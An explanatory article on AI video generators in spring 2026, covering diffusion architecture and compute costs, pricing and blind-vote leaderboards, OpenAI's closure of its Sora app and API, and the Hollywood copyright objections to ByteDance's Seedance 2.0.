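# Google's Veo 3.1 Lite, the closure of OpenAI's Sora and the AI video releases of spring 2026

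## The events of spring 2026 and how AI video is made, sold and ranked

AI video generators are programs that make short clips, usually a few seconds long. Some work from a written description (text-to-video) and some from a still image plus a description (image-to-video). Others take images, clips or sound and keep the people, objects, style or motion in them (reference-to-video). Many now produce speech, music and sound effects together with the picture, which the industry calls native audio. In early 2026 the companies selling such models included OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google; ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok; Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group; and PixVerse, a video specialist founded in 2023. Between mid-February and mid-April OpenAI announced that it was leaving the business, while the other four brought out new models or widened access to them:

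- February 12: ByteDance presents Seedance 2.0, which it had just released in China, in *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026).
- March 24: OpenAI announces that it will close its video app Sora, as the news agency AP (2026) reported the same evening.
- March 30: PixVerse (2026) launches V6, the latest version of its main model.
- March 31: Google launches Veo 3.1 Lite, its cheapest video model, as a preview, meaning a release that may still change or disappear.
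- About April 3: Alibaba launches Wan2.7-Video. The day comes from GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud releases Wan2.7-Video video generation model*.
- April 14: ByteDance opens the Seedance 2.0 API to businesses and individuals generally, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats*. An API is the interface through which developers send requests to a model from their own software and pay by use.

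OpenAI announced Sora's closure on March 24, 2026. AP and Axios (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026) reported it that day, and OpenAI's list of retired products, *Deprecations*, records that the company notified developers on the same date. OpenAI kept the app and website running until April 26 and set September 24 for the end of the API, according to its page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. These events are often misdated. Tech Jack Solutions' *PixVerse V6 Launches with 20+ Camera Controls and Native Audio* wrongly says that OpenAI shut Sora down on March 30, the day of PixVerse's launch, and Cliprise's *Google Launches Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) wrongly dates the announcement to March 31, the day of Google's launch.

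Google launched Veo 3.1 Lite seven days after the news of Sora's closure, and 9to5Google wrote on launch day of "OpenAI's Sora exit last week". A launch on the same day would have looked like a coincidence or a stunt. A week was too short to build a model in response, but long enough to rewrite the announcement or reconsider the price.

Seedance 2.0 was not new in April either; it was two months old when it went on wider sale that month. ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), dates the Chinese release to early February, and CnTechPost reported an overseas release through CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing app, on March 27.

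### From prompt to clip

Companies publish little about how their commercial models work, so the clearest account comes from an open one. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, took apart Wan 2.1, an ancestor of Alibaba's Wan2.7 with open weights, which means that anyone can download its parameters and run it. They regard its design as typical of recent systems. It makes a clip in four stages:

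1. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the later stages can consult.
2. The program fills a grid with random noise. The grid stands for the whole clip in compressed form, four times coarser than the finished video in time and eight times coarser in both height and width.
3. A large neural network, the diffusion transformer, examines the noisy grid alongside the encoded prompt and removes a little of the noise. It then does the same to the result, 50 times over at Wan 2.1's default setting, until the grid holds a coherent scene. Each of the 50 steps takes two passes through the network, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them so that the clip follows the prompt more closely.
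4. A decoder expands the clean grid into full-size frames.

The network can do this because its developers trained it on real footage to which they had added noise. It works on all the frames together instead of producing them one by one. According to MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds*, this method often gives photorealistic results, but it is slow, and the user cannot make changes while the video is being generated.

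In image-to-video, the supplied picture becomes the first frame. Sound is harder to describe, because Wan 2.1 makes silent clips and the sellers of models with sound have disclosed little about how they work. According to the newsletter article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance's previous model generated sound and picture as two parallel streams, while Seedance 2.0 generates them jointly in one system. The attraction of a joint system is that a footstep and its noise, or a word and the lips that form it, come out of the same process. ByteDance has not disclosed the architecture, the number of parameters or the training data.

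### Why a few seconds cost so much

The expensive stage is the third. Wan 2.1's transformer divides the compressed grid into patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of the final picture across four frames. For a clip of T frames, H pixels high and W wide, Delavande and colleagues give the number of patches as

(1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16).

A clip of 81 frames at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) therefore has about 76,000 patches. The transformer compares every patch with every other patch, in every layer, on every pass. This comparison, called self-attention, lets a face in the last frame match the face in the first, but the work it takes grows with the square of the number of patches. By the paper's formulas, this squared term accounts for more than four-fifths of the transformer's arithmetic at this clip size. Doubling the length of a clip roughly quadruples the computation, and doubling both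 height and width multiplies it by about 16. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of noise-removal steps, so halving the steps halves the work.

The researchers checked these predictions on an Nvidia H100, a standard data-center chip, at resolutions from 256 by 256 pixels to 3,520 by 1,980. Measured running times differed from the predictions by 14 percent on average when they varied resolution, by about 10 percent when they varied length and by 2 percent when they varied the number of steps.

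The small version of Wan 2.1 took nearly seven minutes on the chip to make five and a half seconds of silent video, and used about 90 watt-hours of electricity. The large version took 31 minutes and used 415 watt-hours. By the estimates that the paper cites, an AI-generated image takes about 2.9 watt-hours and a piece of generated text about 0.05. Commercial services are surely more efficient, because the researchers ran public code without standard optimizations such as reusing intermediate results, which Wan's developers found could cut the work by a factor of up to 1.62. Even with such savings, video would still use far more electricity than text.

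List prices do not follow these curves closely. A company that charges by the second charges twice as much for eight seconds as for four, although the self-attention work is four times as great. This is probably one reason sellers cap clip length, at eight seconds for Veo 3.1 Lite and 15 for Seedance 2.0 and Wan2.7-Video. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times the pixels of a 720p frame, which implies about five times the self-attention work, yet Google charges 60 percent more for 1080p on Veo 3.1 Lite. Either the commercial models use less computation than these figures imply, or the sellers set prices by something other than computation, or both.

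Buyers also pay for clips they can't use. A generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different result each time, and some results show a hand with six fingers or leave out half of what the prompt asked for. Buyers therefore care about the cost per usable clip, which is the price of one attempt divided by the share of attempts good enough to use. If half are good enough, each usable clip costs twice the list price.

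ByteDance's figures show how much this can matter. In the paper *Seedance 2.0*, the company's evaluators scored clips from one to five and counted a three or better as usable. On following the prompt, 85 percent of Seedance 2.0's text-to-video clips passed, against 54 percent for Google's Veo 3.1. If accurate, those rates add 18 percent to Seedance 2.0's effective price and 86 percent to Veo 3.1's. The gap deserves some suspicion because ByteDance tested its own product on its own benchmark. Each rate also covers only one quality, so a clip that follows the prompt may still fail on motion or sound.

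### Credits, seconds and tokens

Consumers mostly use these models through an app. They type a prompt, get a clip, and pay, if they pay at all, through a subscription that includes a set number of credits. Longer or sharper clips use more credits. On a hypothetical plan that charges $10 a month for 1,000 credits, with 50 credits needed for a five-second clip, video costs 10 cents per second for a subscriber who uses every credit and 20 cents for one who lets half of them expire. Credits also tie the customer to one company. After closing the Sora app, OpenAI told people with unspent credits that they could use them for Codex, its programming tool.

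Developers use the API. Their software sends a request with the prompt, length and resolution, checks back until the clip is ready, and downloads it. Companies bill for the video they deliver, many of them by the second. Android Authority's *Google introduces a new video generation model as OpenAI shutters Sora app* (2026) reported that Veo 3.1 Lite started at five cents per second for 720p video with sound, or 40 cents for an eight-second clip.

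Other companies charge by the video token, and each second of video uses more tokens at higher resolutions and frame rates. If the token count is proportional to pixels times frames, moving from 720p to 1080p multiplies the bill by 2.25, even though the advertised price per token stays the same. Buyers therefore need to convert a token price into a price per second at a stated resolution to know what they will pay.

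A company can sell through both channels. ByteDance sold Seedance 2.0 to paying CapCut users and, through its cloud services, to developers. But the two groups of customers stand to lose different things if a model is retired. A developer who has built a product on an API needs to know that it will still exist next year, so it matters whether a release is labelled stable or preview. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available (stable) model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview. It gave exactly six months' notice for Sora's API. Google released Veo 3.1 Lite on its platform as a preview rather than a stable model.

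Most sellers also offer the same model family in several tiers. In March, Google's tiers were, from highest to lowest, Veo 3.1, Veo 3.1 Fast and Veo 3.1 Lite. Lite costs less than half as much as Fast and runs at the same speed, according to Google's *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*. ByteDance has Seedance 2.0 and an accelerated version, Seedance 2.0 Fast. Tiers let a seller charge an advertising agency more for the best picture without losing the business of an app that makes thousands of throwaway clips a day and won't pay that much. They also lower the cost per usable clip, since a filmmaker can try ten versions of a shot on the cheap tier and pay the full rate only for the one worth keeping.

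One way to build a faster tier is distillation, in which developers train a second model to do in a few steps what the original does in dozens. In the human tests for *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026), the generators ran their networks four times per clip, compared with 100 times for Wan 2.1 at its default settings. The raters compared these fast generators with one another, so the tests did not measure how far they fall short of a slow one.

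### Blind votes and Elo scores

Whether a cheap tier is a bargain depends on how good its clips are. There is no agreed way to measure that, and the industry relies on votes. The two dominant rankings are Arena (formerly LMArena), which researchers from UC Berkeley created, and the Video Arena of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. In both, a person watches two clips made from the same prompt by two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

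Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes the ranking procedure. It includes changes from October 2026, so the procedure behind the spring scores may have been different. The company counts only votes from evaluators it has screened, and they must let each clip play for at least eight seconds before voting. About one comparison in five is a check with a known answer, and the company discards all of an evaluator's votes from a session if they fail the checks. It ranks silent clips, clips with sound and edited clips separately.

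Artificial Analysis then fits all the votes at once with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that assigns competitors the strengths that best explain who beat whom. It reports these strengths as Elo scores, the scale used in chess. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The overall level is arbitrary, and the company sets it by giving one model, Kling 3.0 Pro at 1080p, a score of exactly 1,000 in its text-to-video rankings.

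On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by D points should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a lead of 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, and 1 divided by 1.75 is 0.57, so the higher model wins 57 votes in 100. This assumes a constant of 400, which is the convention in chess and which *3DCodeBench* (2026) uses for its arena of 3D models. A gap that separates several places on a leaderboard can therefore mean that 43 viewers in 100 preferred the lower model. In Arena's text-to-video table of April 8, the models in second to fifth place stood within eight points of each other, with margins of error between 8 and 16 points, so their order was close to arbitrary.

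Voters also reward qualities that a buyer may not care about, such as attractive faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) used people's choices between real and AI-generated portraits to simulate 10,000 Elo tournaments. The AI portraits led by about 124 points when they had the more attractive faces, but finished narrowly behind when the real portraits did. The study used still images, but video leaderboards are full of faces too. The choice of prompts also skews results, a weakness that the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) finds in arenas generally. Artificial Analysis samples its prompts evenly across ten uses, from advertising to architecture, though most of the prompts specify a photorealistic look.

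The Artificial Analysis vote leaves out much of professional work. It shows ten-second clips, so a model that can hold a scene together for 15 seconds gets no credit for the last five. The rankings cover text-to-video, image-to-video and editing but not reference-to-video, so they are of little use to a studio that needs the same actor in the same coat across 20 separate clips. Editing is scored separately, and a high rank for generation doesn't predict a high rank for editing.

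The rankings also leave out failed attempts, because voters have nothing to judge when a model refuses a prompt or returns an error. When a model declines part of the editing test, for instance because the footage contains real people, Artificial Analysis scores it on the prompts it completed. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. It tested nine language models that make videos by writing code, a different technique with the same problem. The human ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with an automated ranking of the delivered videos. Counting each missing video as zero lowered the correlation to 0.77 and moved Google's Argon model from fourth place to seventh.

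## Sora from its app launch in September 2025 to its closure

OpenAI previewed its first Sora model in February 2024 and released it to the public that December. On September 30, 2025, the company launched Sora 2 and an iPhone app, also named Sora, which it closed in 2026.

Sora 2 made speech and sound effects along with the picture, but OpenAI put most emphasis on physics. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), older models would distort a scene to give users what they had asked for. For example, if a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway, whereas in Sora 2 it would bounce off the backboard. OpenAI cared about physics partly because it saw video models as a route to programs that simulate the physical world, which could help to train robots. World simulation was the only part of the Sora project that it kept in 2026.

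The app resembled TikTok, with a vertical feed of short clips, all made by AI. A user typed a prompt and waited a few minutes for a ten-second video, and could also rework other people's clips. The main attraction was a feature that put users in the videos. They recorded their face and voice once, and the app could then place them in any scene. They could also let friends use their likeness, and could later withdraw permission or remove a clip. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) described the feature under its original name, "cameos". Cameo, a company that sells personalized celebrity videos, went to court over the word, and OpenAI then renamed the feature "characters", according to longform.social.

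At first the app was free, invitation-only, and limited to the United States and Canada. OpenAI's only plan for earning money was to sell extra clips if demand exceeded its computing capacity. It also promised not to optimize the feed for time spent, and named doomscrolling and addiction among its concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and deleted it, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026).

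OpenAI employees tried the app in late September and gave it mixed reviews, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026). Some thought a social network built around engagement would hurt the company's brand. Others worried about letting the public make realistic videos at all, even with safeguards.

### Downloads, users and revenue

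The public was keener. Dailey reported in *OpenAI’s Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store* that the app topped Apple's US chart within three days and passed a million downloads in under five. Axios noted that this was faster than ChatGPT. In early November OpenAI loosened the invitation rule and released an Android version, which had 470,000 installs on its first day.

Monthly downloads of the Sora app peaked in November 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* reported 2.5 million downloads in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, using data from the app-tracking company Appfigures. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* put February at about a million, down from 3.3 million in November. Neowin's December figure is doubtful, because Sherwood News' *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot*, which also used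 Appfigures data, counted 1.5 million iPhone downloads and 1.7 million Android downloads that month. That total would mean downloads barely fell before the new year. Either way, monthly downloads fell by about two-thirds between November and February.

Downloads measure curiosity more than use, and the user counts are hard to compare because different companies counted different things. Jin and Toonkel cited figures from Similarweb, a company that estimates web and app traffic, of roughly a million users worldwide at the peak and fewer than 500,000 later. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* specifies that these are daily users. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) gave Sora an average of 4.7 million monthly users in March, using data from Sensor Tower, another tracking company. If both estimates are about right, roughly one monthly user in ten opened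 the app on a given day, a poor rate for an app meant to compete with TikTok.

Sora also earned very little directly. Neowin reported $1.4 million of consumer spending in the app, or about 15 cents for each of the 9.6 million downloads its monthly figures add up to. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, most of Sora's revenue came from subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans, which the $1.4 million leaves out, though it is often quoted as everything Sora ever made, for example in PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026). The $20 plan included a limited number of 15-second clips at 720p, and the $200 plan included clips of up to 25 seconds at 1080p from a better model, Sora 2 Pro. Developers paid separately through the API. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people subscribed for the video, so there is no good figure for Sora's total revenue.

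### Deepfakes and copyright

Users soon found that the app blocked little. Altman had let everyone use his likeness, and people put him in absurd and sometimes violent videos, which he did not seem to mind. Users also made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., who could not consent, saying he had a dream of a new Fortnite season or of looser content rules on Sora. His estate complained, and OpenAI removed his likeness. OpenAI also cracked down on videos of Michael Jackson and Mister Rogers, the children's television host, but only after family estates and an actors' union protested, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

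These cases exposed a gap in the consent system. OpenAI had promised at launch that users alone would decide who could use their likeness, but the controls covered only people who had recorded themselves in the app. They didn't protect the dead or living people who had never opened it. Advocacy groups and academics also warned about sexual or otherwise nonconsensual images of private individuals, who have no estate or union to complain for them. OpenAI added a visible watermark and a hidden digital label to downloaded clips, which identified the clips as fake but didn't help people who objected to being in them.

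Copyright was a problem from the first week. Axios compared OpenAI's approach to the one it took with ChatGPT's image generator, which could already recreate the worlds of *Star Wars* and *The Simpsons*. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Kills Sora After Six Months*, OpenAI first expected rights holders to request the removal of each video, then switched to asking their permission three days after launch.

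Dailey thought the loose rules had helped the app because they helped clips to spread. Stricter rules don't explain the app's failure very well, though, because if they took effect in early October, downloads kept growing for another month, helped by the Android release. The app's novelty may have worn off instead.

### The Disney agreement

In December 2025 Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter alleging copyright infringement "on a massive scale". The next day it announced a three-year partnership with OpenAI.

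Disney would license more than 200 characters for use in short Sora videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to the press release, quoted in 404 Media's *Disney's OpenAI Sora disaster shows AI will not save Hollywood*, Disney would also become a "major customer" of OpenAI's APIs, give its employees ChatGPT, and show selected Sora videos on its streaming service Disney+. Fans would be able to make videos with the characters from early 2026. OpenAI would pay no licence fee in cash, and the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

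The deal gave OpenAI famous characters it could use legally, and it gave Disney evidence that a studio could license its characters to AI companies as well as threaten those companies with lawsuits. Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told investors in February that Sora clips would soon appear on Disney+. OpenAI was also testing a business version of Sora with extra safeguards, which selected Disney executives were to use for marketing campaigns and special effects. Disney expected to introduce it as early as that spring.

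Accounts differ on how Disney, OpenAI's partner in a billion-dollar deal, learned of the closure, but in both it had less than a day's notice. Reuters, in a story BusinessWorld ran as *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, reported that teams from the two companies worked together on a Sora project on the evening of Monday, March 23, and that the Disney team got the news 30 minutes after the meeting ended. "It was a big rug-pull," said the person who described it. Jin and Toonkel reported that many Disney executives found out less than an hour before Tuesday's public announcement. Both accounts could be true if the people on the project heard on Monday night and many executives heard on Tuesday.

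The deal had never closed, and no money had changed hands. One of Reuters' sources said the companies were still discussing other ways to work together. By March 29, Jin and Toonkel described the relationship as effectively dormant and said Disney was talking to more than a dozen other partners about AI tools.

### The announcement and the timetable

OpenAI's own staff did not get much more warning. Some members of the Sora team were surprised by the news on Tuesday morning, and the company had published a 750-word guide to using Sora safely the day before. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* took this as a sign that OpenAI decided in a hurry. But Reuters reported that executives had been debating Sora's future for some time, so secrecy is a more likely explanation than haste.

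Altman told employees on March 24 that OpenAI would wind down all products that used its video models, not just the app. According to the Wall Street Journal's first report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*, this included the version for developers, and ChatGPT would not get video either. The researchers would continue to work on world simulation, meaning models that predict how physical scenes unfold, for use in robotics.

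The public announcement gave no end dates. OpenAI later said the app would close on April 26 and the API on September 24, which left app users 33 days and developers six months. It told users to export their videos as soon as possible because it would permanently delete their Sora data after any final export period.

Developers had longer, but OpenAI gave them no replacement to move to. The company normally recommends one when it retires a model. Its notice about Sora listed the whole Videos API and both models, sora-2 and sora-2-pro, but left the replacement column blank, so anyone with a product built on Sora had to find another supplier.

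### How much Sora cost to run

Two figures for Sora's costs circulated after the closure. Jin and Toonkel reported that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. PetaPixel wrote that it cost $15 million a day to run, and Sacra used the same number.

The larger figure is an estimate that Forbes made in autumn 2025, a few weeks after launch. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, first worked out the cost of a single ten-second clip, using a method that Windows Central reproduced. He assumed that each clip used four graphics chips for eight to ten minutes, or about 40 minutes of chip time in total, and that renting a chip cost just under $2 an hour. That comes to about $1.30 per clip. Forbes then multiplied that cost by the number of videos it assumed the app's estimated 4.5 million users made. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reported the result as what Sora "could"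 be costing, but by March 2026 reports had dropped that caveat.

Forbes estimated spending on chips during the app's boom, using rental prices and an assumed number of clips. The Wall Street Journal reported a loss (costs minus revenue) months later, when the app had half as many daily users. Its figure came from one unnamed person with inside knowledge, and the article does not say whether it covered research and staff. Kotaku's *OpenAI's video plagiarism app Sora was reportedly losing $1 million a day* quotes the Journal's sentence with its attribution, which many later retellings leave out.

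The cost per clip is the soundest part of the Forbes estimate. An analyst at the research company SemiAnalysis said that it "seems reasonable", according to Forbes' own video on Dailymotion. OpenAI was charging developers $1 for a ten-second Sora 2 clip, which is at least in the same range. It is also broadly in line with the half-hour of chip time that Delavande and colleagues measured for a shorter, silent clip from the large version of Wan 2.1. If a clip cost $1.30, each daily total implies a certain number of clips and chips:

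| | $1 million a day | $15 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second clips per day | about 770,000 | about 11.5 million |
| Clips per user, with 1 million daily users | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Clips per user, with 500,000 daily users | 1.5 | 23 |
| Chips busy around the clock | about 21,000 | about 320,000 |

The lower figure looks realistic, since an average of one or two clips per daily user is believable in an app where many people only scroll. The higher one would have required a million people to make 11 or 12 clips each, every day. That was possible in the autumn, when the app allowed 30 free clips a day, but it would have been an extraordinary average. By the spring it was close to impossible, because the free allowance had fallen to about five clips a day. Even if 500,000 users had made all five, the daily bill would have been $3.25 million, and subscribers and developers would have had to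 account for the rest.

None of this proves the $1 million figure. If clips had become cheaper to make by March, the same money would have paid for more of them, and if the loss included salaries or research, less of it came from making clips. But $15 million a day is not a reliable estimate of what Sora cost, and certainly not of what it was losing when OpenAI closed it.

On October 30, 2025, a month after the app launched, Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, called the economics "completely unsustainable" as OpenAI began selling extra clips to people who had used up their free ones.

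### Why OpenAI closed it

According to Jin and Toonkel, OpenAI was running short of chips and falling behind in its most valuable market. During 2025 software engineers took to Claude Code, a programming tool from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. By March 2026 OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed computing power for the coding and business products that would run on it. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The Sora team was about to start training another video model, for use inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI calculated what that would cost and cancelled the training run. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* summarizes this as the cancellation of training runs for new video models, but Jin and Toonkel mention only one. OpenAI first planned to keep selling video through ChatGPT after closing the app, and then decided to drop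 video altogether.

OpenAI gave much the same reason in public. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company was assigning its computing power to whatever produced the most long-term economic value. This explanation also suits OpenAI best, since a company preparing to sell shares would much rather talk about discipline than about a failure, so the alternatives are worth checking.

Demand for AI video held up even though demand for Sora was weak. Kling AI, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March against Sora's 4.7 million, and its weekly users rose 4 percent in the week of the announcement. Kling sells a tool for making videos, whereas OpenAI had tried to build a place to watch them. Sacra argues that people watched AI videos on TikTok and Instagram, where the audience already was, which plausibly explains why Sora's feed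 failed.

It doesn't explain why OpenAI also closed the API, whose customers had no use for the feed.

Sora 2 had also fallen behind as a tool. By the time of the closure, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video leaderboard, well below models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. OpenAI would have needed a better model to win back paying customers, which meant funding the training run it had just cancelled.

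Cost alone is a weaker explanation for the closure than it appeared in the headlines. Futurism put OpenAI's total loss for one quarter of 2025 at $12 billion, or about $130 million a day, and Sora's $1 million a day was less than 1 percent of that. Sora's use of chips is a stronger explanation. At Mathivanan's rates, $1 million a day would keep about 21,000 chips running, and OpenAI could not quickly buy replacements because all the leading AI companies were short of processing power. Some OpenAI researchers, who could see on an internal dashboard how the company divided its chips, had already wondered why Sora got so many when it earned little and did nothing to improve the language models.

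Legal risk probably mattered least. The complaints were real and embarrassing, but the Disney agreement was about to give OpenAI legal access to the characters users wanted most, and the company gave the agreement up. If copyright had been its main worry, OpenAI could also have closed the public feed and kept the business version with its safeguards.

The best explanation is therefore that OpenAI had more valuable uses for its chips, in large part because demand for Sora was weak. If Sora had kept growing, OpenAI might have had reason to keep using the chips for it. The decision also reflected OpenAI's priorities in spring 2026, and later that year The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a plan to bring the model back.

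### People harmed by Sora videos

Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI, was not sorry to see Sora close, but he was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because of harm to people. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports his view that in six months OpenAI had normalized a world in which people can't tell whether footage is real, whether it shows a joke or the war in Iran. He said the consequences "will reverberate even if the app is gone."

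The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which republished part of Field's article, summarized the complaint in its headline as a "lack of redress". Gregory did not use those words in the published extract, but the criticism has substance. OpenAI's shutdown page covers exports, refunds and unused credits for customers, but offers nothing to people who appear in someone else's video. Deleting the data on OpenAI's servers does not remove copies that users had already posted elsewhere, and it may destroy the records a victim would need to identify who made a video.

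## Seedance 2.0, from its Chinese launch in February to worldwide sale in April

ByteDance's new model, Seedance 2.0, was better than Sora in most tests, but ByteDance had no licence from any Hollywood studio. OpenAI had a licence to more than 200 Disney characters, which it gave up along with Sora. Within days of Seedance 2.0's launch, the studios were demanding that ByteDance stop. Their objections, and those of actors and Chinese video makers, help explain why the model took two months to get from ByteDance's Chinese apps to open sale.

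### What the model can do

Seedance 2.0 users can attach up to nine images, three video clips and three sound clips to a written prompt, in which they refer to each file by number. In one example that ByteDance published at launch, the first image is a storyboard, and the next three show the character, the setting and the props. The user requests a 15-second film that follows the storyboard's shots and camera movements.

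The finished clip lasts four to 15 seconds, at 480p or 720p, in one of six aspect ratios from a tall phone screen to a wide cinema frame. It can contain several shots, which the model generates in one pass along with the cuts between them. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, this helps keep characters and settings consistent between shots. The native audio is stereo.

The same model can also edit video. Users can supply footage and ask for a different character, action or style, or have the model extend the scene before or after the clip. They can also combine these tasks, for example by replacing a person in a video with someone from a photograph.

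ByteDance credited part of the model's performance to "a sparse architecture", the only hint it gave about the technology beyond the joint generation of sound and picture. The term usually means either that each piece of the input passes through only part of the network, or that the network compares only some of the patches in a clip with one another. ByteDance didn't say which it meant, but either would reduce the computation needed to generate long clips.

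### ByteDance's own tests

The most detailed evidence on quality comes from ByteDance's own benchmark, SeedVideoBench 2.0, which the company designed with experts from the media industry. Software measured properties such as the stability of motion. For aesthetics and other matters of taste, experts rated clips without knowing which model had made them. The technical report *Seedance 2.0* gives these average scores for text-to-video, on a scale from one to five:

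| | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 |
| Picture follows the prompt | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| Sound matches the picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Sound follows the prompt | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.24 |

The gap is wider at the top of the scale. Two-thirds of Seedance 2.0's clips scored four or better for motion, compared with 28 percent for Kling 3.0 and 7 percent each for Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1.

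The prompts somewhat favored Chinese models, since four of the 17 sound categories covered Chinese dialects, conversation, variety shows and opera, and only one covered English. But Seedance 2.0 scored 4.17 for the quality of English sound, a full point ahead of Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1, so language doesn't explain its lead. Sample size is a bigger worry. Many category scores are multiples of a seventh or a fourteenth, which suggests that each averages only seven or 14 ratings. ByteDance's claim to have come first in 29 of 30 motion categories, and tied in the other, is therefore less reliable than the overall averages.

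ByteDance also published tests in which rival models beat Seedance 2.0, which makes its other results a little more believable. In a test of extending videos, Veo 3.1 scored 2.78 out of three for following the user's instructions and Seedance 2.0 scored 1.93, although Veo could extend only videos it had made itself. Two Kling models followed editing instructions slightly better than Seedance 2.0. In another test, users supplied a first frame and a video whose movement the model had to copy. Kling 3 Omni preserved the frame much better than Seedance 2.0, scoring 4.31 out of five against 2.71, but copied the movement less well.

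The report also documents distorted sound, lip-sync errors when several people speak, and trouble keeping several characters consistent. Seedance 2.0 nevertheless ranked at or near the top in independent blind votes in April.

### The launch in China and the first objections

From February 12, people in China could use Seedance 2.0 in ByteDance's AI assistant, Doubao, and its image and video app, Jimeng. Screen Daily named the second app as Dreamina, Jimeng's international counterpart. A review of the model by the reseller 302.AI describes developers abroad hunting for Chinese phone numbers to register.

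The clip that made Seedance 2.0 famous showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Other clips mixed stars from superhero films and video games, and some drew millions of views, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis. The Motion Picture Association (2026), or MPA, which represents the major Hollywood studios, responded on the day of the launch. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of releasing a service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement" and told it to stop infringing immediately. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, condemned the unauthorized use of its members' voices and likenesses.

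The studios complained about the use of their copyrighted films and characters, while the actors complained about the use of their real faces and voices, which copyright does not protect. ByteDance could therefore satisfy one group and still be in dispute with the other.

According to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), Disney took the first formal step by sending a cease-and-desist letter about videos with recognizable elements of Marvel and *Star Wars*. Disney was still OpenAI's partner at the time, so it was objecting to the lack of a licence rather than to AI videos of its characters in general. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent letters.

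The MPA followed with a cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance on February 20. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that the group had never before sent such a letter to a major AI company. The MPA gave ByteDance until February 27 to confirm in writing what steps it had taken.

The letters alleged that Seedance 2.0 produced videos that copied protected characters, and that ByteDance had trained the model on the studios' films without permission. Disney called this a "virtual smash-and-grab" and Warner Bros. wrote of "a deliberate design choice", according to ArcaMax. ByteDance could deal with the first accusation by blocking certain prompts and images, but filters would not make the model lawful if the training itself broke the law.

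The MPA argued that ByteDance had built infringement into Seedance 2.0 by training it on studio content and then releasing it without safeguards, as The Decoder reported in *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026). The group thus rejected in advance a defence ByteDance might have offered, that users were to blame because they wrote the prompts and supplied the pictures.

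The public evidence for the claim about training is suggestive but incomplete. If a model can draw a famous character from a written prompt, its training data almost certainly included that character, but the images could have come from trailers, fan videos or posters as well as from the films. Seedance 2.0 also accepts reference images, so some of the offending clips may have copied a picture the user supplied. Outsiders can't settle the question because ByteDance has not disclosed its training data.

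### What ByteDance changed

ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards, but gave no details. The MPA wrote that it needed "far more than general statements".

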